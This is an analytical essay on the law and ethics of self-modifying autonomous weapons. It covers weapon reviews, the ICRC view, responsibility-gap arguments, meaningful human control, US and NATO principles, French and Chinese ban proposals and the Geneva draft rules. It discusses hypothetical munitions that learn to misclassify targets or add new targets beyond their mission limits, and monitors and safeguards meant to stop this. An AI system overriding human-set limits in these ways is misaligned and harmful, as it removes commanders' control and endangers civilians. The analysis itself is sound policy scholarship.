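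Shorter intervals between reviews help because the weapon learns less in each one. For target recognition, however, the interval might have to be so short that a person approves every update, and the weapon would then no longer be modifying itself. By this argument, weapons could do far less learning about targets in the field than regular field reviews would seem to allow.

Separating optimization from new behavior does not remove the problem. The goal of attacking tanks stayed the same while the tractor's score rose. McFarland and Assaad avoid calling this harmless optimization because they also test whether the legal risk has grown. But measuring that risk is most of the work of a review. The distinction works better for aiming, where engineers can test how a change affects where shots land.

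McFarland and Assaad acknowledge that the number of weapons is a further problem, since 200 munitions that learn separately could each need their own review. Copying one munition's parameters to all the others would reduce the number of reviews, but would also spread any mistake that munition had learned.

### When unpredictability makes a weapon indiscriminate

A second legal limit applies even to states that have not joined the Protocol. Customary law prohibits weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, which are those that nobody can direct at a specific military objective or whose effects nobody can limit as the law requires. It also prohibits indiscriminate attacks. Whether an attack is indiscriminate depends on the circumstances, so a commander can use a generally lawful weapon to carry out an unlawful attack.

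In the March 2026 version of its position paper, the ICRC applies both rules to autonomous weapons that people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain. It calls their use "tantamount to blind firing." Its concern is greater if machine learning can change how the weapon works after an attack begins, causing the weapon to apply force in ways its user did not foresee. The ICRC concludes that a machine-learning weapon would likely be indiscriminate by nature if a commander could not reasonably anticipate its effects, and wants a treaty to ban such weapons.

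Lawyers disagree about when an attack begins, but the ICRC puts the start at activation, the last moment when a person can judge the strikes to come. On that view, a munition that learns in flight changes during an attack its commander has already judged. If it learns on the ground between flights, the commander can at least demand test results before launching it again.

Lundgren and Wood argue that it would be "fundamentally illegal" to deploy a weapon that can change its own internal states and perhaps its programming. They cite Article 36 and Article 51, which bans indiscriminate attacks. Read literally, this claim is too broad, since even a munition with frozen software changes an internal state when it updates its estimate of the wind. Elsewhere they say only that weapons with live learning would likely be illegal, which is easier to defend.

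Every weapon is somewhat unpredictable, so unpredictability alone cannot make a weapon unlawful. Gunners do not know exactly where a shell will land, but they know from firing many of the same kind how widely such shells scatter. A munition that has just retrained itself, however, is no longer the version that was tested. A learning weapon could still be lawful if its designers showed that learning cannot push its effects beyond limits the commander knows. The ICRC's comparison with blind firing is fair for weapons that learn in flight without such limits.

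### The case for letting weapons learn

Target-recognition software that doesn't learn in the field can also kill civilians. If snow makes the munition mistake more tractors for tanks, a version that adapts to snow could spare the tractor drivers. In that case, banning all learning would preserve the procedure but put the people it is meant to protect at greater risk.

Some evidence supports this argument. *Validated Adaptation for Aerial Crowd Monitoring at Mass Gathering Scale* (2026) tested drones that count people in crowds. Over 525 controlled runs, adaptation without human labels removed 30 to 49 percent of the error that changed image conditions caused. This reduction is large, as are the gains that Amar and Lindenbaum found. But neither experiment measured how often software mistakes a civilian vehicle for a target, and that mistake can become more common even as the average error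 falls.

Models can also be updated without learning in the field. The US Navy, for example, can retrain its underwater drones' recognition models in a few days, with people in charge of the process. In-field learning is therefore most useful where a few days is too long or there is no communications link. *Continual Field-Adaptive Models (CFAMs) for Post-Deployment Physical AI* (2026) describes those conditions, in which connections are absent or intermittent, the data are unbalanced, and nobody selects the training examples. Bad labels are also hardest to catch in these conditions.

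McFarland and Assaad quote the legal scholar William Boothby, who would accept a weapon that learns to detect civilians more reliably but not one that learns to loosen limits that reflect targeting law. Engineers can sometimes apply this distinction by building a system so that learning can only make it hold fire more often.

### Technical compromises

The most modest compromise is to let the munition learn only about navigation, such as how its airframe responds to wind, while the recognizer stays frozen. The way it recognizes tanks would not change, and the ICRC calls for a new review only when learning affects how a weapon selects or engages targets. But navigation determines which vehicles the munition passes, and a position error could take it outside the search box, so it would need an independent check on its position before any attack.

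Designers can also fix outer limits on the area, flight time, target types and number of attacks, and prevent the learning software from altering them. Draft rules negotiated in Geneva would forbid a weapon to change such limits itself. These limits reduce the harm a mistake can do, but they do not prevent mistakes within them. A stricter design would keep the frozen recognizer and let the munition attack only if both the frozen and the learning version score a vehicle at 0.9 or more. The tractor that has risen to 0.91 in the learning version still scores 0.85 in the frozen one, so the munition would not attack it.

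With two locks, learning can block an attack on a particular vehicle but cannot allow one that the frozen version would reject. The munition therefore still won't attack a tank that the frozen version fails to recognize in snow. Blocked attacks can also prolong the search, and a munition that passes up a real tank may later encounter a tractor that both versions mistake for a tank.

What a weapon learns in the field is easier to remove if it is stored separately from the core model. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026), a survey of robots that improve after delivery, finds that recent systems tend to put changes in add-ons and external memory, which are relatively easy to test and reverse. The CFAM design likewise freezes the core model and stores new skills in a separate memory. On a munition, erasing that memory would restore the reviewed baseline. Until someone erased it, a bad lesson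 stored there could affect an attack as much as one stored in the core model.

In shadow mode, the learning version runs alongside the frozen one without controlling anything. After the flight, people examine the vehicles on which the two versions disagreed, replace the software's guesses with their own labels, repeat the old tests, and approve or reject the new version. An approved version is treated as an ordinary update, which raises the usual question of whether it makes the weapon "new." The weapon does not benefit from the learning during the flight itself, and the comparison misses mistakes on which both versions agree. A munition also destroys its records when it attacks, unless it has already transmitted them, so reviewers would mostly see flights on which it found nothing to attack, and little of the behavior they most need to check.

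Run-time assurance leaves the learning software in control while the weapon stays within a safe range. If a monitor detects that the weapon is about to leave that range, a simpler controller that engineers have already verified takes over. McFarland and Assaad quote a 2018 document from the office of the US defense secretary that recommends this kind of architecture for the most adaptive systems, to hold them to "allowable, predictable, and recoverable behaviors."

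The monitor has to act while recovery is still possible. Suppose the munition flies straight toward the edge of its search box at 50 meters per second, needs 200 meters to turn away, and takes one second to switch controllers. The monitor must start the switch to the simple controller at least 250 meters from the edge. Engineers can calculate and test this distance without knowing what the software has learned. They can set and test limits on flight time and the number of attacks in the same way.

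Nobody has an equally simple check for whether a vehicle is a tank. If a small, verified program could answer that question, the munition would not need a learning recognizer. The monitor could instead look for unfamiliar images and, when it detects them, switch to the frozen recognizer or forbid attacks. But in the crowd-counting experiments, how much the images had changed did not indicate how much accuracy had fallen. Such a monitor might therefore interrupt a munition that was working well, or fail to interrupt one that was making serious mistakes.

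For target recognition, the safest fallback is to hold fire, preferably with a person able to intervene. In the ICRC's view, technical safeguards alone do not satisfy a commander's duty to take precautions. The commander may have to choose a different weapon if using it is feasible and it would let a person stop an attack and reduce the harm to civilians.

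## The surrendering soldiers example: who answers for what a machine has learned

After an unlawful attack, a court or a bereaved family wants to know who did wrong. They can start with the person who approved the update if an ordinary update caused the attack, but if the weapon changed itself, nobody approved the change. Philosophers have argued for two decades about whether anyone can fairly be blamed in that case.

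### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias began from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose among alternatives. With ordinary machines, this principle usually shows who is at fault. The manufacturer describes how the machine behaves, and an operator who uses it as described takes over both control and responsibility. For example, someone who burns down a house with a candle is at fault, but the manufacturer is at fault if the candle explodes.

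Matthias then imagines a Mars rover that learns. It photographs the ground, records how hard each stretch was to cross, and uses those records to choose a route. It then drives into a hole. The operator did not command this, and the programmer can reply that the algorithm was sound and that the rover acted on experience it gathered after landing. In another example, an office elevator that adapts to traffic leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor. Its manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the elevator had changed its own parameters.

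The reasoning is that blame requires control, control requires predicting what the machine will do, and nobody can predict a machine that changes its own rules in use, so nobody is fairly to blame for some of what such a machine does. Only the claim about prediction depends on learning. Nobody can read the parameters of a frozen recognizer either, but engineers can test it, and it will not change afterward.

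Matthias also argues that society cannot do without learning machines, citing planetary exploration, traffic control and medical diagnosis. This is the weakest part of the argument when applied to weapons, because a state can use target recognizers that no longer learn.

### Sparrow's case

*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) applied the problem to war. An aircraft controlled by artificial intelligence bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly signaled that they want to surrender. Sparrow stipulates that nothing has malfunctioned and that the machine understands the situation and acts for reasons. It might have decided that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, or it might want to frighten other soldiers or avenge destroyed robots. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge.

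Sparrow argues that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. In his view, killing people when nobody can be held responsible treats them "like vermin," and their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. In practice, courts also cannot prosecute a war crime without a culprit. Sparrow accepts that accidents happen in war, and objects only to weapons that typically make it impossible to hold anyone responsible.

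The programmers are at fault if they were negligent. But if they warned the army that the weapon might attack the wrong people, the army took on that risk. If the weapon learns, its choices may reflect its experience as much as its programming. Sparrow compares blaming the programmers for those choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

Armed forces would rather hold the commander responsible, as they do when an artillery shell lands off target. Sparrow thinks this works for existing weapons such as shells, which do not choose whom to hit. Once a machine really chooses its own targets, the commander's order influences the attack without determining it, so punishing the commander becomes unfair.

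That leaves the machine to hold responsible. An army could lock it up or destroy it, but Sparrow argues that this is punishment only if the machine can suffer in a way that would make people feel they had wronged it if it turned out to be innocent. Such a machine would be a moral person, so losing it in battle would be as bad as losing a soldier, which would defeat the purpose of sending machines.

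Sparrow likens these weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control fully but too immature to bear the blame themselves. Having a person approve every attack would avoid the problem, but Sparrow expects armies to give that up eventually because combat is getting faster and enemies can cut the communications link.

*No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, a reply in the same journal, argues that autonomous weapons are not wrong in principle and that Sparrow's argument rests on an incoherent assumption. The objection has some force, because Sparrow has to treat the aircraft as enough of an agent to take the decision away from its commander, but not enough of one to be responsible for it. Children are agents of that kind, but they have wants and fears, and there is no reason to think a target recognizer has either.

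But a weapon can kill people who are surrendering without having any motives. Suppose the loitering munition carries a second recognizer that blocks an attack if it detects a white flag near the tank. During a snowy month, this recognizer learns to treat white cloth as snow. When a tank crew climbs out waving a white sheet, the munition attacks them.

This could have happened in two ways. Engineers could have retrained the recognizer on winter images that included no flags, and an officer could have approved the update. Or the munition could have learned the mistake by itself over three flights. The parameters and the deaths are the same in both cases, but no one approved the change in the second.

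### Who could answer for the attack

Whoever authorizes a risky system could answer for the risk. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives the example of a driver who is too drunk to avoid a crash but is responsible for having chosen to drink and drive. An official who allows a weapon to learn has likewise chosen to let it behave in ways nobody foresaw. Matthias's own account supports this, because it holds that the designer of a machine that learns by trial and error must explicitly permit errors. The designer controls the decision to permit them.

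This reply meets much of Sparrow's concern about fairness, because the official answers for taking the risk and not for choosing to kill the crew. But the official needs some idea of how large the risk is. If the frozen recognizer misses 2 flags in 1,000 tests, an official can accept or refuse that rate and defend the decision later. After a month of learning, the rate might be 0.1 percent or 40 percent, and nobody has measured it. The official took a known risk if good evidence showed that learning could not raise the rate above 1 percent, and was reckless without such evidence.

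The reply therefore holds even when nobody approved the particular change. The gap remains only when the official had good evidence that turned out to be wrong, and that case is much closer to the accidents Sparrow accepts.

In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of sufficiently high standing accepts responsibility for whatever the machines do, so that there is always someone to hold responsible. The best argument for this is that a general who has to accept that responsibility may refuse to field the weapon. But agreeing to take the blame does not necessarily make someone guilty. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warn that legal blame without real control may be unfair and hard to enforce in court.

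Under the legal doctrine of command responsibility, commanders are criminally liable for war crimes by their forces if they knew or should have known of them and failed to prevent or punish them. The doctrine does not fit this case well, because it presupposes that a subordinate committed a crime, which a munition cannot do. By the same reasoning, though, a commander who hears that munitions have been ignoring white flags and keeps launching them is at fault, whether or not anyone approved the change in the munitions' behavior. The case against the commander is weak after the first attack, but becomes strong if that attack is reported and a second follows.

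The state is easier to hold responsible than an individual when a weapon has modified itself, because a state answers for the conduct of its armed forces regardless of which officer, if any, approved the software. Under Additional Protocol I, it may have to pay compensation for violations. But the attack must still have broken a rule, and the state could argue that it took every feasible precaution against a failure nobody could foresee. Even if the state pays, Sparrow would object that no person has been held responsible for the deaths.

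Several people can also share the blame. In the update case, the engineers left flags out of the training images, the testers failed to check for them, and the officer approved the result without asking. Together, these mistakes may fully explain the deaths. If the munition learned on its own, the designers may have set its limits too loosely, or the crew may have ignored a warning. But if they were all careful, none of them is to blame, however many people were involved.

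### Meaningful human control as a theory

The group Article 36 and others have called for people to keep "meaningful human control" over the use of force, so that someone can prevent such attacks. The phrase became popular before anyone had defined it in detail. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set out to define it in a way that engineers could use.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from a theory of responsibility by the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza, in which people control an action if the process that leads to it is their own and responds to reasons. A person with agoraphobia may see a good reason to go outside and help someone but be unable to, because the fear does not respond to that reason. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon as part of the process that leads to a soldier's action, and adapt both requirements to it.

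The first becomes tracking: a weapon tracks human reasons if its behavior would change whenever those reasons, or the facts that matter to them, changed. If a commander would call off an attack because children were present, the weapon must detect children when they are there, not report them when they are absent, and hold fire when it detects them.

Good test results alone do not prove tracking. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. This worked because most of the wolf photographs had snow in them, but the program would have labeled a husky in snow a wolf.

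The second requirement, tracing, is that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands what it can do and realizes that others may rightly blame them for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require the same person to meet both parts. If programmers know a weapon's limits but consider its use the commander's responsibility, while the commander accepts that responsibility but overestimates the weapon, nobody meets the requirement.

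Neither condition requires a person to approve each attack, which Peter Asaro and some other critics of autonomous weapons demand. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also reject the scholar Roorda's view that following NATO's existing targeting procedures is enough. They doubt commanders can judge everything they would need to. Citing Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, they list six matters for a general to consider before deploying such a weapon, including whether civilians may be present and whether the enemy could tamper with the software.

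Control in this sense does not make an attack lawful. A commander who is fully in control and knowingly uses an unsuitable weapon for an unlawful attack is plainly guilty.

Engineers can test whether an updated surrender recognizer responds to the right features, because the new version is frozen. They can show it the same tank crew with and without a white flag, in snow and on grass. The result should change with the flag and not with the snow. This test would have exposed the fault before the update reached the munition.

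An approved update can still fail the tracing condition. If the engineers know that the training images contained no flags but leave safety to the officer, and the officer assumes the recognizer can handle flags, the officer's signature does not put the munition under meaningful human control.

Self-modification can improve tracking while weakening tracing. A munition that adapts to snow may get better at distinguishing tanks from tractors, and so do what its commander wants more reliably, while people understand its behavior less well. In the white-flag case, tracking also fails, but nobody would find out until they tested the new version or it attacked.

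Whether a self-modifying weapon can meet the tracing condition depends on what someone has to understand about it. If understanding the learning procedure is enough, almost any competent designer who accepts blame would qualify, and the condition would rule out very little. If someone has to understand what the weapon has learned, changes to target recognition during a flight would fail the condition.

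The stricter reading fits the theory better. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want tracing to ensure that someone can prevent harm as well as take the blame for it, and people cannot prevent a fault they do not know about. A designer could still satisfy the stricter reading by limiting what learning can affect, for example with a frozen surrender recognizer that the learning software cannot override.

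### What official principles would require of an update log

Armed forces have adopted similar ideas in more general terms. In February 2020, the US Defense Department adopted five ethical principles for artificial intelligence: it should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The department reaffirmed them in a memorandum the following year (Department of Defense, 2021).

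NATO adopted six principles in 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. In its plan for autonomous systems, NATO applies all six to systems that use AI.

In the American version, "traceable" means that relevant personnel have "an appropriate understanding" of the technology and how it was developed, and that others can audit the methods, data sources and documentation. For the winter update, the log would need to identify the old and new versions, the training images and their source, the training method, and the tests with their results. It should also list what nobody tested. An auditor could then find that the images contained no flags.

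NATO's principles also call for verification and validation by the alliance or its members, so the log should record who checked the update and what they found. Under NATO's accountability principle, "clear human responsibility shall apply," which is a good reason to name the person who approved each version. The American principles make personnel responsible for AI but do not explicitly require a name for each update.

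A system is "governable" if it is designed to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and can be disengaged or deactivated if it shows unintended behavior. This principle concerns abilities more than records. To show that a system has these abilities, the log would have to record what triggers a shutdown, which earlier version is ready for a rollback, and when someone last tested the rollback.

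NATO's governability principle is nearly the same but adds "appropriate human-machine interaction." Neither version specifies whether a person must deactivate the system. If jamming cuts the munition's radio link, the munition can comply only by disengaging itself.

A munition that modifies itself would have to keep its own log, recording its parameters before and after each change and the images that caused the change, and transmit that log before attacking. Investigators could then reconstruct what changed, but even a complete log would not prove that anyone understood the change before the attack.

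The principles are too general to decide the white-flag case. Neither set bans self-modification. A designer who knows how the munition learns could claim an "appropriate" understanding of it, while a critic could reply that the designer needs to know what it has learned. "Unintended" is just as hard to apply. The engineers wanted the munition to learn to ignore snow, and it did, but they did not want it to ignore white flags. If the munition shuts down only after someone recognizes its behavior as unintended, the shutdown comes too late to prevent the first attack.

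CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, judges that the five American principles are not enough to put responsible AI into practice, from development to operations. NATO has tried to make its own principles more specific. It set up a review board in 2022 to help apply them, and it calls for more standards, assessment templates and testing in its revised AI strategy.

Even the existing guidance does not always affect what engineers build. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports a congressional watchdog's finding that some of the Pentagon's AI weapons and projects do not closely follow its own guidelines.

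The future of the American principles is also uncertain. In a strategy issued in January, the Department of War (2026), as the Defense Department now calls itself, says that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." Under the heading "responsible AI," it asks for models without ideological tuning or usage policies that may limit lawful military uses. It orders officials to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the strategy but does not mention the five principles.

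The U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), a bill Senator Schiff introduced in June, would legally require AI weapons to follow the principles as they stood on January 1, 2025. It would also require records detailed enough for a review after an attack, and forbid a weapon to expand its authorized targets, area or time limits without explicit human authorization. That ban might not cover the white-flag case, because the munition attacked a tank inside its search box and within its time limit. The bill would separately require monitoring for changes that call for new tests or legal review, which could catch the fault if someone noticed the change in time.

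The bill would make a designated commander accountable for each engagement or class of engagements, however much AI contributed to the attack. This comes close to Champagne and Tonkens' blank check. But the bill defines that commander as the highest-ranking officer in the chain of command with authority over the weapon, and that officer may be the person least likely to know what the weapon's surrender recognizer has learned.

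## French and Chinese proposals against weapons that change their own rules

France and China have each proposed an international ban that treats a weapon's ability to change itself as part of what makes it unacceptable. Both have argued for their bans at talks in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that states extend with protocols on particular weapons. The proposals use similar language, but the French ban would cover some weapons that an army might build, while the Chinese ban would cover almost none.

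### Full and partial autonomy in the French opinion

The French government renounced fully autonomous weapons in April 2019. In January 2020, the armed forces minister asked the ministry's Defence Ethics Committee for advice. The committee's *Opinion on the integration of autonomy into lethal weapon systems* (2021) sets out where full autonomy begins and why France should refuse it.

The committee thinks that people make a weapon's rules, since they write its software, including any rule that lets the weapon disregard its other rules. It notes that some experts call a weapon that can "modify its own programming" an oxymoron, because a person must have programmed it to do so. The committee therefore asks how much freedom the programmers have given the weapon.

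The French government reserves the term "lethal autonomous weapon system" for weapons it calls "fully autonomous." Such a weapon can change its own operating rules, particularly those for engaging targets, beyond a set framework of use. It can also compute decisions and act on them without a human commander assessing the situation. A year earlier, French members of parliament had used the term more broadly, for any weapon that chooses and engages targets by itself in a changing environment.

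A weapon that the committee calls partially autonomous can also identify and attack targets by itself, but commanders first assess the situation and assign the task, with limits on time and place. The weapon has safeguards against failure, misuse and commanders who neglect their duties, and it cannot make a lethal decision that would alter its own field of operation. The loitering munition with a frozen recognizer belongs in this group if it has those safeguards.

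The committee rejects full autonomy mostly for reasons of command. A weapon that changes its own rules breaks the chain of command and conflicts with a constitutional principle that keeps France's leaders free to decide how to use the armed forces. The committee also sees no assurance that such a weapon would comply with humanitarian law. It gives the example of an armed person with an adult's build and a child's features, a case that soldiers themselves do not always resolve the same way. It adds that these weapons would violate military values such as honor and dignity, and could cause "an identity crisis or cohesion meltdown" in the forces. The committee concludes that France should refuse to make or export them but continue research, partly to learn how to defend against them.

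Only the argument about command explains why the committee objects to self-modification in particular. A munition whose recognition software is fixed cannot change the limits its commander set, but it is no better than a self-modifying one at judging the armed child, and a soldier might find it just as undignified.

### What the committee recommends on learning

The committee expects that even partially autonomous weapons may carry software that lets them change their own rules, or another weapon's, during a mission. It warns that a weapon could learn unwanted behavior outside its intended use. It also foresees a mismatch between what the weapon can do, what commanders want from it and what troops have trained for.

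The committee's clearest advice is to keep machine learning off-line, so that people control both the data and the changes to the system, but it gives this only as an example in the discussion. The committee does not ban in-field learning. In its formal guideline, which is weaker, it says only that the conditions for continuous learning during a mission "should be clearly specified."

It is much stricter about the mission itself. Only the chain of command may change the targets of a mission in progress, and a weapon should never be able to leave its framework without the command's intervention. In an emergency, commanders must receive an alert and explicitly approve any new framework. One weapon may not give another a mission outside the original framework without the commanders' prior approval. Under these rules, the munition could report that it had found no tanks and request twenty more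 minutes, but it could not extend the search on its own.

For longer-lasting changes, the committee says commanders may change a weapon's mission themselves, but changing its field of employment requires a regulated technical and operational process. France also repeats the legal review of a weapon in service if innovations change its functions enough to put the earlier approval in doubt.

In one passage, however, the committee does not rule out exceptional cases in which overriding a weapon's specifications would bring an operational advantage and commanders might accept it. Unless a commander approves each override, as the guideline on emergencies requires, this is hard to reconcile with barring a weapon from ever leaving its framework on its own.

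### What the French government adopted

The armed forces ministry promised to study the opinion. In the statement that the French outlet ActuIA published, it also condemned any wish to develop, use or export weapons that could change their own rules for lethal force beyond the framework originally set.

In *Resolution 78/241 « Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems »* (2024), a submission to the UN Secretary-General, France adopts the distinction between full and partial autonomy. It wants a new CCW protocol that would ban fully autonomous weapons and regulate partially autonomous ones so that people can approve "any substantial modification of the mission's parameters." The main text does not include the committee's advice that systems learn only off-line.

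An annex by France and six other European states describes fully autonomous weapons as capable of setting their own objectives or of "modifying, without any human validation, their initial programme or their mission framework." This is broader than the committee's definition, because a change to the program is enough even if the mission framework stays the same. But the same sentence describes these weapons as operating "completely outside human control," which suggests a much rarer kind of weapon. France (2024) used the narrower idea again in a working paper later that year, describing systems that act "without any form of human subordination."

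### China's five features

China listed five features of lethal autonomous weapons in a paper of April 2018, which Kania (2018), in *China’s Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, quotes. China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) repeats them with small changes, now as the basic characteristics of "unacceptable" weapons:

- Lethality, meaning a sufficient lethal payload and the means to deliver it.
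- Autonomy, meaning that no human intervenes or exercises control during the entire task.
- Impossibility of termination, meaning that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started.
- Indiscriminate killing, meaning that the weapon kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
- Evolution, meaning that the weapon learns autonomously by interacting with its environment and expands its functions and capabilities to a degree "exceeding human expectations."

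China's 2022 paper would ban only weapons with "all of the five characteristics" and takes the CCW protocol on blinding lasers as its model. Gerald Mako, a researcher affiliated with Cambridge University, interprets the list the same way in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), as does the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will in its *CCW Report*. But China also writes that the characteristics "should include but not limited to" these five, which leaves some doubt. States could use that wording to add further grounds for a ban, or further conditions that would narrow it.

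A weapon that lacks one of the features is not necessarily acceptable to China. An acceptable weapon must always be under human control, allow people to suspend it at any time, and comply with humanitarian law. A munition that attacks only tanks but cannot be recalled fits neither the acceptable nor the unacceptable category, and the paper leaves open what states should do about it.

The evolution criterion is also hard to apply. It is unclear whether a recognizer that only becomes more accurate has expanded its functions. "Human expectations" could mean those of the designer, the commander or an outside expert. If the designer's expectations count, a company that planned for its weapon to acquire new targets could argue that the weapon had done nothing unexpected, and the criterion would not cover the most deliberate cases. China itself encourages more specific criteria for autonomy and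 evolution.

### Three munitions under both definitions

Three versions of the loitering munition show what each definition would cover. All three carry a warhead and attack without needing approval, but their crews can call off an attack by radio. Each starts with a mission file that allows attacks on tanks only. The first has a fixed recognizer. The second retrains its recognizer in flight to identify tanks in snow. The third can add new classes of target to its list, and it adds trucks after several flights over trucks that travel with tanks.

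| Munition | French committee (2021) | French government (2024) | China (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen recognizer | Partially autonomous, allowed with safeguards | Regulated, not banned | Not banned |
| Relearns what tanks look like | Probably partially autonomous | Banned on a literal reading | Not banned |
| Adds trucks to its targets | Fully autonomous, refused | Banned | Not banned |

The relearning munition is the difficult case for France. Its mission file still allows only tanks, so it appears to have stayed within its framework. But if it has learned to classify tractors as tanks, it could attack something its commander never allowed, and the mission file would not show the change. The committee's definition would probably miss this, and its advice to do all learning off-line would prevent it only if the armed forces followed it.

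The government's wording would cover the relearning munition if "initial programme" includes the learned parameters. The term should include them because they largely determine what the recognizer does. The requirement has an effect only if people must validate the change itself. A manufacturer could object that someone validated the learning procedure before launch, but if that were enough, the definition would rule out almost nothing, as with the tracing condition.

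Both French definitions cover the munition that adds trucks to its targets, because it widens its own mission and no commander has assessed an attack on trucks. A commander could avoid this by allowing "military vehicles" as targets from the start. The munition would then stay within its framework when it added trucks, but before launch the commander would have had to consider the danger to civilians in similar trucks.

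China's ban would not cover any of the three. The munition that adds trucks to its targets is lethal and arguably evolves, but its crew can stop it. If jamming cut the radio link for the whole flight, the munition would also be autonomous and impossible to terminate, giving it four of the five features. The ban would still not cover it, because it attacks only vehicles it recognizes as tanks or trucks and so does not kill regardless of targets.

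Existing law already forbids weapons that kill regardless of target, so China's ban would not outlaw any additional weapons. The evolution criterion only narrows the ban, because it excludes equally indiscriminate weapons that do not learn.

### Do these bans cover only weapons nobody wants?

Kania made this criticism of China's definition in 2018, arguing that such a ban could be symbolic and implicitly legitimize every autonomous weapon outside it. A weapon would need only a failsafe that shuts it down after a malfunction to fall outside the definition. On the day China's delegation called for a ban, the Chinese air force released details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms. A 2011 Chinese military dictionary, which Kania also cites, defines an artificial intelligence weapon as one that automatically pursues, distinguishes and destroys enemy targets, and all three munitions would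 fit that definition.

Mako adds that weapons outside China's ban may still fail to distinguish civilians from combatants, and that China is developing many of the capabilities its definition leaves out.

France could face a similar criticism. According to a heading in a 2020 report by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, a fully autonomous lethal weapon is of no operational interest to the forces. An army would lose very little by giving up such a weapon. An earlier French report on artificial intelligence, published by AI for Humanity, had warned against a definition so exclusive that it "would not cover any of the relevant systems."

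In June 2022, France and six other European states proposed to ban weapons operating "completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command." The group Article 36 called this wording incoherent, "a political and intellectual dead end," and urged the seven to abandon it. The word "completely" is a problem because someone has to launch a weapon, and a state could always present the launch as control.

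An outer limit can still be worth agreeing on even if no army wants to cross it today. States adopted the protocol on blinding lasers in 1995, before armies had used such weapons on the battlefield, and it left other military lasers legal. States can give up a weapon more easily before they have paid for it or come to depend on it. Armies may also change their minds. The French committee thinks that terrorist groups or some states may seek fully autonomous weapons regardless of the effects, in some cases even on their own troops. The committee's own exception for overriding specifications suggests that a careful army might be tempted too.

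This reply works better for the French proposal than for the Chinese one. An army whose radio links keep failing might well want a munition that can add trucks to its own target list, and the French ban would prohibit that munition. France would also put rules for the remaining weapons into the same protocol, whereas China would let each country choose its own measures. China's limit would become useful if China dropped indiscriminate killing from its list of conditions, because a weapon could then be banned for evolving beyond anyone's control.

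### Where France and China stand now

France and China have largely swapped positions on whether to negotiate. In April 2018, France explicitly rejected any move to negotiate new law on fully autonomous weapons, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018). At the time, China supported a ban on using these weapons, but not on developing or producing them.

In September 2025, France, but not China, was among the 39 treaty members that signed Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025). Moyes (2025) reported in *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* that the signers considered the draft elements from the Geneva talks ready for formal negotiation.

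A month later, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said that it supports negotiating a binding instrument "when the conditions are mature." In November, 156 states supported a UN resolution calling for the elements of an instrument to be completed, and China abstained. China's *Working paper* (2025), from the same month, calls the CCW the most appropriate forum and insists on consensus, but does not restate the five features. China does not appear to have dropped them, since Mako found the criteria unchanged through 2025 and no shift in early 2026. The Geneva expert group adopted its final report by consensus on September 4, 2026, its chair told a United Nations (2026) preparatory meeting, so neither China nor France blocked it.

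## The Geneva draft rules of 2024 to 2026 on self-modification

In September 2026, the Geneva expert group adopted a report containing draft rules for autonomous weapons, two of which cover changes to a weapon. One would keep a weapon from altering the limits that people set for its mission, and the other would have states review a weapon again after important modifications. Delegates were still arguing about the second rule in the final week, mostly over how large a modification must be to require a review.

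### How the talks work

The states in the CCW, which now number 128, first agreed to discuss autonomous weapons in 2013, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2023 they told a Group of Governmental Experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature," as quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The group could therefore draft the possible contents of a treaty even though its members still disagreed about whether to have one.

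The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) works by consensus, so a single state can block a text. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, worked from a "rolling text," a draft that went through many versions from 2024 on. *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), the version of December 18, 2025, opens with a reminder that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus." A state that dislikes one clause can therefore hold up all the others. This gave the chair good reason to prefer wording that opposing governments could each accept, which tends to be vague.

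### The clause on mission parameters

The December draft lists measures by which states "should" ensure human judgment and control. One is to ensure that a weapon's mission parameters "cannot significantly be modified by the system without human intervention." The clause includes real-time machine learning as one way such a change might happen.

The word "should" makes this a recommendation. The draft also introduces the measures with "inter alia" ("among other things"), so a state could claim to keep control in some other way.

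The draft does not define mission parameters, but a neighboring measure mentions limits on the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. These are roughly the limits that the loitering munition's crew sets before launch. On this reading, the learned parameters inside the recognizer are not mission parameters, though engineers call both "parameters." The clause therefore has the same gap as the French committee's definition, because a munition that learns in flight to classify tractors as tanks still has a mission file that allows only tanks. A lawyer could reasonably argue that the type of target has changed in substance, but that argument helps only after someone has noticed the mistake. France's 2024 wording is broader because it also covers changes to a weapon's "initial programme."

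"Cannot" is the strictest word in the clause. It requires the weapon to be unable to change its limits, which engineers can test. They can store the search box, flight time and target list where the learning software has no write permission, then try to make the software change them.

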